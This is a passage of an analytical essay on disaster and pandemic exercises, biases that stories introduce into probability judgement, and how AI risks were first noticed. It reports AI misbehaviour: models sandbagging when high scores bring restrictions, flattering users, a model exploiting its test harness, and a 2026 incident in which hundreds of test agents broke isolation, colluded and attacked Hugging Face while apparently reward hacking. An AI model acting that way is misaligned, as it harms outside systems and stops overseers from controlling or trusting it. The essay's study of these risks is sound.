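Many of the physical predictions were very good, although Beriwal had an interest in choosing comparisons that showed this. Pam's projected death toll was about 40 times too high, partly because it was based on 64% of people staying, while perhaps 15% stayed in Katrina. If deaths were proportional to the number who stayed, the projection would fall to about 14,000 (61,290 × 15/64), which is still more than nine times the real figure. Katrina also moved faster than Pam and passed about 15 miles east of the city, so the remaining gap may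 reflect both a milder storm for New Orleans and an excessive estimate.

Pam's frightening death toll may have encouraged officials to order the evacuation, as Beriwal suggests, but she gives much of the credit to accurate weather forecasts and news coverage. The exercise had mostly left out evacuation before the storm. FEMA considered the original proposal too expensive, so Louisiana cut this subject and five others. Witnesses told the Senate that other studies had already covered pre-storm evacuation. At the hearing, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said that the state had also dropped the possibility of levees breaking. Officials had therefore thought of this risk but removed it from the exercise to save money.

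The lack of buses was a different kind of failure, because the exercise had dealt with it at length. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants reported that planning to transport people was less than 10% complete. A city official said New Orleans had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. The group calculated that governments should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm, but no level of government arranged them. Katrina arrived a month later, leaving very little time, but FEMA had postponed an earlier follow-up in September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

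Some of the draft plan did work. Rescuers used a method from the workshops in which boats and helicopters left people on the nearest high ground and went back for more, while other transport took them on to medical centres. The Senate report calls this only half successful, because rescuers brought thousands of people to dry land but many then waited a long time for transport. The Louisiana National Guard also used Pam's lessons about distributing food and water.

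Pam mainly made a known danger more specific. The best candidate for a discovery is a modest one, that no plan existed for teaching displaced schoolchildren elsewhere. IEM estimated that the storm would displace about 252,000 of them, and Beriwal says the gap became clear at the first workshop. Officials started to write a plan, and Katrina displaced about 247,000 pupils. People find this kind of gap when they have to say what happens to everyone in the story, though the only evidence for it here is the contractor's account.

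### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. More than 900 people took part, including ministers, health officials and local emergency planners. The government's report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It also raised concerns about whether care homes and other social care services could cope if hospitals discharged patients to free up beds. In spring 2020 English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many without a Covid test.

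Cygnus began in the seventh week of its imaginary outbreak, so participants practised coping with an illness that was already widespread. They did not practise the decisions ministers faced in early 2020 about how to stop a disease from spreading, such as whether to test people, trace their contacts or close schools and businesses. The choice of disease also mattered. The UK's official Covid inquiry found that the country had prepared only for influenza and so for the wrong pandemic, according to a summary by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn, *The Covid Inquiry has published its first in a series of reports* (2024).

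Again, health officials had already considered the problem that Cygnus left out. In February 2016 they had held a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes MERS, and had discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Neither exercise led to enough follow-up. Work on Cygnus's recommendations was still incomplete when Covid arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

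The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommends holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and creating an independent body responsible for preparedness. The second proposal seems more important. Another exercise would probably have repeated Cygnus's findings, whereas an independent body could have asked each year why the follow-up work wasn't finished.

### Left out, overruled or ignored

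An exercise can fail to prepare people because it left out the problem, because the organisers overruled the result, or because nobody acted on its findings. The table shows the clearest examples.

| Exercise | Left out | Overruled | Recorded but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval War College | Kamikaze attacks | None known | Games that the Navy's staff dismissed |
| Millennium Challenge | Attacks on American forces travelling to the Gulf | The loss of the fleet | Van Riper's report, which got no reply |
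| Hurricane Pam | Broken levees; most evacuation before the storm | None known | The need for buses and drivers |
| Exercise Cygnus | Stopping the disease from spreading | None known | Doubts about social care |

Omission is the most common failure, and every exercise has a clear example. This is partly inevitable because no exercise can include everything. Only the kamikaze attacks seem to have been left out because nobody thought of them. Van Riper had asked to attack the arriving forces, but the organisers refused, and other officials had already considered broken levees and a coronavirus. A more imaginative writer would not have helped much in those cases, because somebody with authority had to keep the problem in the exercise and then pay to fix it.

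Failing to act on an exercise's findings did the most visible harm, in New Orleans and in Britain, but four famous cases can't show how often this happens. Suppose officials hold 1,000 exercises, each exercise reveals one serious problem, and officials fix 900 of the problems. If 5% of the imagined disasters then occur, 45 will hit places that fixed the problem and five will hit places that didn't. The 45 may cause so little trouble that nobody investigates them, while the other five become national scandals. A researcher who studied only the scandals would conclude that officials always ignore exercises, although they ignored only one in ten.

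Scripted games are even harder to count. The public heard about Millennium Challenge because Van Riper emailed a complaint to colleagues and somebody leaked the email to the *Army Times*. If he had accepted his orders quietly, Blue's victory would probably have looked genuine.

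## How detailed stories change judgement

Hurricane Pam's exaggerated death toll may still have done some good by encouraging officials to order an evacuation. A frightening story can prompt people to prepare without helping them judge the danger accurately. Psychologists have studied how stories affect the accuracy of people's judgements since the 1970s, though usually with stories much shorter than a scenario.

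### Likelier than its own ending

*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The others estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

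This is a conjunction error, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains that nobody who read the short version had seen any mention of an invasion, so they probably didn't take it to mean a suspension without an invasion.

Participants chose from nine categories, in which 0.1% and 0.5% were adjacent, so the story moved the typical answer by only about one step. But the inconsistency is larger than the gap between the two averages. If half of all suspensions would come with an invasion, someone who gives a 0.47% chance to both events happening together should give a suspension 0.94%, nearly seven times what the other forecasters gave it.

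Much of the error seems to come from causal links between events. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the questionnaire asked instead about one man having had a heart attack and a different, unrelated man being over 55, the error rate fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both being true. In Kokotajlo's method, the writer asks a similar question at every step, taking the earlier years as given. This is the right question for deciding what happens next, but a reader can easily mistake the answer for the probability of the whole story.

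A motive can have the same effect. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked several crimes by how likely the police were to find that he had committed them. Half ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" above drug addiction. Only 23% did so when the wording was just "killed one of his employees", although that also covers murder for any other reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive is most persuasive when it is reasonable but would not have come to mind by itself. Dr Reeves's fear of the Pentagon in Forethought's story about a coup is such a motive, and it may make readers overestimate the chance of a coup.

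Scenarios also favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a dozen separate obstacles, such as a war or a shortage of electricity, each have a 5% chance of stopping an intelligence explosion. The chance that at least one of them will is 46% (1 − 0.95^12), but no single obstacle seems likely enough to include in the scenario. This bias makes disasters seem likelier, and it does the same for scenarios in which a careful plan succeeds, such as *AI 2040*, because the plan can fail in many ways but work in only one.

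### What imagining does

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without reading a chain of causes that leads to it. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one, and the same was true for Ford. Earlier experimenters had asked people to explain how an event might happen, which gave them reasons to believe in it. Carroll argued that making an event easier to picture is enough to make it seem more likely.

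Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds list several similar results, including one in which people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In their own experiment, students imagined catching a disease, and the effect depended on the symptoms. Those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who had to imagine vague or unfamiliar ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. If this holds for AI, a scenario will most increase belief in dangers that are already easy to picture, such as robots surrounding the White House. Someone who tries and fails to picture gradual disempowerment may end up less worried than before.

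These experiments weaken some of the evidence that people learn from working on scenarios. Kokotajlo brought his expected date for advanced AI forward while drafting the sequel to his 2021 story, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising grew more afraid of a preventive war after watching dozens of games. They may have learned something real, but they had also spent a long time picturing these events, and we can't tell from their reports how much of the change came from learning and how much from imagining.

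### Canada at 158%

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is best known for showing that political experts who draw on many ideas ("foxes") predict better than those who rely on one big theory ("hedgehogs"). Tetlock also tested scenario consultants' claim that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006).

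Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The Canadian exercise divided a break-up into increasingly specific stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Atlantic provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, so they also became less accurate.

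In an invented example, an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together, 20% that only Quebec leaves, and 10% that the country breaks up further. She spends an hour imagining the two kinds of break-up and raises them to 48% and 40%, because each story now seems quite plausible. She doesn't revise the 70%, so the total is 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of the outcomes with the best stories. A wider break-up would still have 25% instead of the original 10%, and Canada staying together would have 44% instead of 70%.

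Foxes who specialised in the country did worst, probably because they knew enough to supply convincing details and were open-minded enough to take them seriously, whereas hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and kept their estimates. Overall, closed-minded experts still lose more through inaccuracy than they gain by making bold predictions, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the same book. But the people who write and review AI scenarios tend to be specialists who take unusual possibilities seriously, and such people were the most easily misled in Tetlock's exercise.

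### Good for finding, bad for weighing

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked experts how history might have gone differently. Many could surprise themselves by thinking through a particular "what if", even when it conflicted with their theories. But the more effort they put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

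Suppose a safety institute's staff know of 20 unusual dangers, two of which are serious. They give each a 1% chance of being serious and investigate only those above 3%. After a week of writing stories about the dangers, they raise every estimate to 5%, investigate all 20 and find the two serious ones. The week was worthwhile if a first look at a danger takes a few days. But dividing the institute's budget according to the new estimates would be a big mistake, because the stories raised the estimates for the 18 false alarms just as much as for the two real dangers.

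In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker defended scenario planning by arguing that it uses one bias to counteract another. Most people are too sure of a narrow range of futures, and their tendency to be swayed by a good story leads them to widen it. It is hard to know when to stop, since nothing ensures that the two biases are the same size.

Despite their results, Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities. Intelligence agencies seem to separate the two uses. *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke, 2019) reports that analysts learn different techniques for generating scenarios than for forecasting.

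Modifying the standard way of building scenario sets can also get people to consider surprising extremes, as Derbyshire (2025) showed in a controlled experiment reported in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. This may help with the lack of surprises in many published sets, though people can consider more extreme outcomes without finding one that matters.

### Stories about AI catastrophe

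Critics of AI catastrophe stories worry instead that the stories distract people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

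The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential risk. The experiments were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so the results are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a minister with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose which concern to address, even though voters can worry about both.

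A headline also differs greatly from a scenario. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which can rise for good reasons or bad ones, so their results don't show whether anyone made a conjunction error. A closer test would give some readers the story of *AI 2027* and others a plain list of the same dangers, with the same reasons for each but no dates, characters or order of events. If those who read the story rated an AI takeover as more probable, the difference would come from the storytelling. If they could also name more specific weaknesses, such as the loophole that keeps Agent-2 from British testers, they would have learned about the risks as well as become more alarmed.

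### Rival stories

Writing a second story to counter the pull of the first may do little on its own, or even do harm. Considering many stories about Canada led Tetlock's experts to give probabilities that added up to 158%. In the freight workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran, seeing several scenarios barely changed average confidence.

Intelligence analysts have a more disciplined version, called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they compare each piece of evidence with every explanation they can think of. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports a test of this method on a probability task. Analysts recently trained in the method used it, while others from the same intake worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the others were slightly more accurate and gave more consistent probabilities.

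Rival scenarios probably help most when they cover possibilities that don't make good stories. The two endings of *AI 2027* don't do this, because both involve very fast progress. A useful rival would describe years in which AI progress slows for many mundane reasons. Its author would also have to move some probability from the original scenario to the new one.

### Probabilities before the plot

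Writers can estimate the probability of each step before they write the whole scenario. The evidence for this remedy is better, though it comes from a much simpler task. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. They tried several ways of asking, and counted an error whenever the second estimate was higher.

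| How the question was put | Students | Made the error |
|---|---|---|
| In percentages | 147 | 65% |
| In percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Estimating the parts first roughly halved the errors, and counting people instead of using percentages helped even more. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies, and Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the dispute. In this experiment, the errors became rarer but didn't disappear. Someone forecasting AI could use the same method by imagining 100 worlds that all start from today and estimating in how many of them China steals a leading model. Because nobody can count those worlds to check her answer, the exercise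 can make her estimates consistent but not necessarily accurate.

Making probabilities consistent still seems worthwhile. In the study of intelligence analysts, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to fit together and then combining several analysts' answers cut the average error by 61%. A scenario team could do something similar by giving a probability to each of its stories and to the futures nobody has written, so that the total is 100%.

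The best evidence that training can limit the effects of scenarios on judgement comes from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned participants to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount of training in probability, or no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

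Participants then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. Their scores could range from 0 (perfect) to 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. Among people working alone, forecasts from the first week of a question averaged 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Over the whole year and all participants, scenario training clearly beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training by a smaller margin.

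So scenarios don't have to make people less accurate. The warnings may be the reason, since Tetlock, one of the researchers, had seen what happened with Canada. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, while an AI scenario covers years.

### Grading by other people

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts, so that planners imagine several futures and forecasters judge how likely each one is. Grading the forecasts then shows whose judgement to trust. In a forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters into teams, and these teams beat everyone else by a wide margin in the second year. If their earlier success had been luck, they would have fallen back towards the average.

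That ranking was based on 85 questions about many different countries. Few scenarios make that many separate predictions that can be checked. The first grading of *AI 2027* covered only 15 predictions, and its authors did the grading. An outside grader would remove the conflict of interest but would still have too few results to tell skill from luck. The most important steps in a scenario also tend to come last, so they can't be graded in time for the grade to be useful.

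Other people's estimates are available much sooner. Tournament forecasters who worked alone were more accurate when they could see the spread of other people's answers, and teams that discussed the questions were more accurate still. Scenario writers could therefore ask outsiders to estimate the probability of each step before and after reading the story. Publishing both sets of estimates would show how much the story had changed people's judgement.

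## AI problems noticed by other routes

An outside grader could say how accurate a scenario was, but not whether people would have noticed its dangers without it. To judge that, we need a comparison group of AI problems chosen without regard to scenarios, and a record of how people first noticed each one.

### Eight problems from an official list

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the emerging risks of general-purpose AI under eight headings. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it covers evidence up to December 2025. The comparison group contains one problem from each heading. Each problem had to be specific and have evidence from real use or experiments.

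The rule leaves some choice. For example, chatbots that make up facts and agents that exceed their authority both qualify under reliability, and political propaganda and flattery both qualify under manipulation.

The list is also somewhat unfair to scenarios, because it favours problems that have already left evidence over catastrophes that may come later. But it omits bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered and which people noticed without scenarios. Including them would have made scenarios look worse.

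### How people first noticed them

Sexual deepfakes came to light through journalism. In December 2017 Samantha Cole, a reporter at the technology site Motherboard, wrote about a Reddit user who used machine learning to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The risk soon spread from celebrities to ordinary people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

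Joseph Weizenbaum learned about emotional dependence by watching people use ELIZA. He wrote in 1976 that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in quite normal people, by which he mainly meant that they believed it understood them. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned from his knowledge of the illness, before newspapers began to report many such cases in 2025. Kokotajlo had missed this danger, although his 2021 story included a lonely chatbot user.

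Researchers first identified three problems through theoretical argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources, so even a chess-playing robot might break into other computers unless its designers were careful. In 2014 Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well during testing because good behaviour will get it released. In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, warned that training AI on human approval could produce "sycophants", which do whatever earns praise whether or not it helps.

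Experiments later supported the last two. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's political views back to them. Bengio and colleagues say leading models now regularly identify test questions as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions.

Developers may not test for a problem even after an early warning. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some testers had felt something was slightly off, but that its release process had no specific test for flattery.

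Experts identified two more problems by asking how someone could misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford, described how AI could make hacking cheaper and more common. The danger of AI helping to make chemical weapons became clear after a Swiss government laboratory invited a small American drug company to give a talk on the misuse of its technology. The company's scientists, who wrote in 2022 that they had never considered misuse before the invitation, found that software for avoiding toxic molecules could generate them instead.

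The evidence on entry-level jobs came from payroll records. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in the same occupations. A year later, they reported that employment among the younger workers was 19% below that of their peers. Bengio and colleagues also cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on total employment, so anyone looking only at national totals would have missed the change.

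These routes also use stories. Bostrom introduces his warning with a short imagined history in which AI systems seem to get safer as they get smarter. Cotra explains hers with a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues include several invented attacks. None of these stories proceeds year by year, and it isn't clear whether the story or the argument came first.

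### What the scenarios contained

In the table, a scenario gets a "yes" if it describes the kind of system, what goes wrong and who is worse off, so that a reader would have known what to look for. It gets a "partly" if it describes the situation without the harm, or only a more general version of the problem. The years in the second column are the latest possible dates, since somebody may have described the problem earlier.

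| Problem | First clear description | Route | Kokotajlo's 2021 story | UK scenarios (2023) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 2017 | Journalism | No | Partly | No |
| Flattering chatbots | 2021 | Theory | Partly | No | Yes |
| AI-assisted hacking | 2018 | Expert workshop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | 2022 | Experiment | No | Yes | Yes |
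| Agents exceeding their authority | 2008 | Theory | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Models that behave differently when tested | 2014 | Theory | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | 2025 | Payroll records | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Emotional dependence and delusions | 1976 | Watching users | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The number of clear matches rises from none to four to five, but this is mostly because the later scenarios had more to draw on. By April 2025, people had described seven of the eight problems, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues could include them in *AI 2027* simply by following the field.

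When Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, he could still have discovered three of the eight problems, namely flattery, help with weapons, and the loss of jobs for beginners. The chatbots in his story learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way users reward, which is close to flattery. He mentions workers losing their jobs to automation, but not that beginners would be affected first, and he doesn't mention weapons.

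*AI 2027* could have anticipated one of the problems in the table, and it did. In the story, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil in late 2026 because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. The scenario came out four months before the Stanford study, so this is the table's best candidate for a discovery made by scenario writing. But young programmers had been complaining since about 2023 about a lack of jobs, caused partly by technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic, so the idea could easily have come from the news.

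Several other entries are doubtful. The UK scenarios include cloned voices, which are deepfakes but not sexual ones. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* hides its aims from the people overseeing it, which is similar to recognising a test but not the same. Flattery may have an earlier source, since the financial advisers in Christiano's 2019 story manipulate investors into thinking they have achieved something. If that counts as the first clear description, one of the eight problems came from a story, though its events are not dated.

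Kokotajlo's story would have had a clear match if the comparison had used propaganda instead of flattery. But Bengio and colleagues find little evidence that AI manipulation is widespread yet. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated.

Eight cases are too few to show that scenarios are useless for discovery. If one in ten AI problems first came from a scenario, a random sample of eight would include none of them 43% of the time (0.9^8). If it were three in ten, this would happen only 6% of the time. This suggests that scenarios are not the usual route, but they could still be an occasional one. Far fewer people write scenarios than run experiments or report news, so the count also can't show which activity would find more problems with another month of work.

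Two ideas from the AI cases reached the official list, though not as headings. In a box on tampering, Bengio and colleagues warn that a small group could gain covert influence by giving AI systems hidden objectives, which is close to Forethought's idea of secret loyalty. They add that other researchers expect security measures to prevent this. In a footnote, they distinguish active loss of control from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important decisions. The writing group included Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The two passages are evidence that these ideas had influence, but part of that influence came from people who helped write the document.

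### A list written in half an hour

On 7 August 2021, the day after Kokotajlo published his story, Dan Hendrycks posted a list of predictions beneath it. He had spent half an hour on the list and asked readers not to take any of the points too seriously. The list has about 20 entries for 2022 to 2026 but no plot, so it gives a rough idea of what an expert could predict at that time without writing a story.

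In the entry for 2026, Hendrycks predicted that AI systems would become very good at using hacking tools, which would make cyberattacks easier, faster and harder to detect. He also complained that effective altruists had done little to use machine learning for defence.

Hendrycks got the direction and the date about right. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. But he also expected attacks severe enough to cause "global instability and turmoil", which has not happened so far.

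| | Hendrycks's list | Kokotajlo's story |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Half an hour | About two months at half-time |
| Some hits | AI passes the bar exam in 2023; Elon Musk returns to AI development; chatbots take users from Google search | Chatbots; notes before answering; teams of models; export controls on chips |
| Some misses | AI scores only about 40% on a hard mathematics test in 2024; models reach ten trillion parameters in 2023 | Agents trained on Diplomacy; an internet divided by propaganda; an easing chip shortage |
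| Main dangers | Hacking; lost work for lawyers and programmers | Propaganda; confusing safety tests; what chatbots say about their feelings |

Hendrycks had helped to create the mathematics test himself, and AI systems passed 50% on it within a year of his prediction.

Of the eight problems in the comparison group, Hendrycks's list clearly contains one, hacking, and partly contains another, jobs. Kokotajlo's story partly contains five and clearly contains none. Kokotajlo spent two months at half-time on the story, or roughly 170 hours, which is about 340 times the half hour Hendrycks spent on the list. That ratio overstates the list's efficiency, because Hendrycks was drawing on years of research and his next half hour would probably have produced less. Still, anyone who mainly wants to avoid leaving out a major danger should probably write a list before starting a story.

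Kokotajlo's story explains why worrying test results might not alarm anyone, which is more explanation than Hendrycks gives in two sentences on the spread of hacking.

Kokotajlo had most of what he needed to think of hacking. People in his story hope for assistants that can browse the web, build websites and buy things, and by 2026 they have them. Taking each year's developments as given should have led him to ask what a criminal would do with such an assistant. Instead he followed one kind of misuse, persuasion, in great detail over several years, which may have left him less attention for others.

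Hendrycks wrote the list in reply to the story, though, so it is not an independent control. He may have left out propaganda because Kokotajlo had already covered it, and he might never have written a year-by-year list without seeing the story. Kokotajlo answered that the list was exactly the sort of thing he had hoped to inspire. He disagreed with Hendrycks about model size, video and programming jobs, but he didn't mention hacking.

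Another reader predicted that AI would end online anonymity by matching people's writing styles, including in everything they had already posted. Kokotajlo's story contains nothing like this either. Two commenters had each added a specific danger within a short time, which suggests that publishing a draft and asking readers what is missing may be more useful than another month of writing alone.

Hendrycks's success is also easier to notice in hindsight. Many people have posted quick predictions about AI, and people rarely go back to the lists that turned out to be entirely wrong. A fair comparison would grade every list and every story from the same month.

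### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test would score them.

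Earlier scenarios had described two of the main features. In *AI 2027*, many copies of Agent-4 work together against their developer, and agents attack real systems in a UK scenario and RAND's exercise.

None of these scenarios had the attack start in a test. In *What 2026 looks like*, the UK's Knife's Edge scenario and *AI 2027*, people use tests to look for danger, and the worry is that they won't find it. The closest precedent came from OpenAI's own testing. The company reported in September 2024 that a model taking a hacking test had found the exercise broken and exploited a fault in the surrounding test system to get the answer. The model never reached another company's computers, but it went beyond the task its testers had set.

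The apparent motive was also more ordinary than in most of the stories. Agent-4 has long-term aims of its own, whereas METR's account suggests that OpenAI's agents were focused on getting a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted. The stalling chatbot in Kokotajlo's 2021 story is a mild example. Omohundro's chess-playing robot is a closer comparison, because it breaks into other computers to pursue a harmless goal.

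As with the Naval War College's games, finding these features after the event is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose there are ten scenarios, and each of three features has an independent 30% chance of appearing in each scenario. The chance that all three appear somewhere in the ten is about 92%. But a safety team reading beforehand needs to see them together, and the chance that at least one scenario contains all three is only about 24%.

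Reviewing the evidence did not give a clear warning either. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. They mentioned that agents might collude with one another, but found little evidence of it in practice. Both statements were reasonable given what researchers knew at the end of 2025, but were out of date by summer 2026.

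Someone writing a scenario that winter could have started with OpenAI's 2024 report and asked what would happen if a thousand agents, all more capable, took a similar test at once. The scenario writer would then have had to decide whether the agents could communicate, what they could reach outside the test, and who would notice first.
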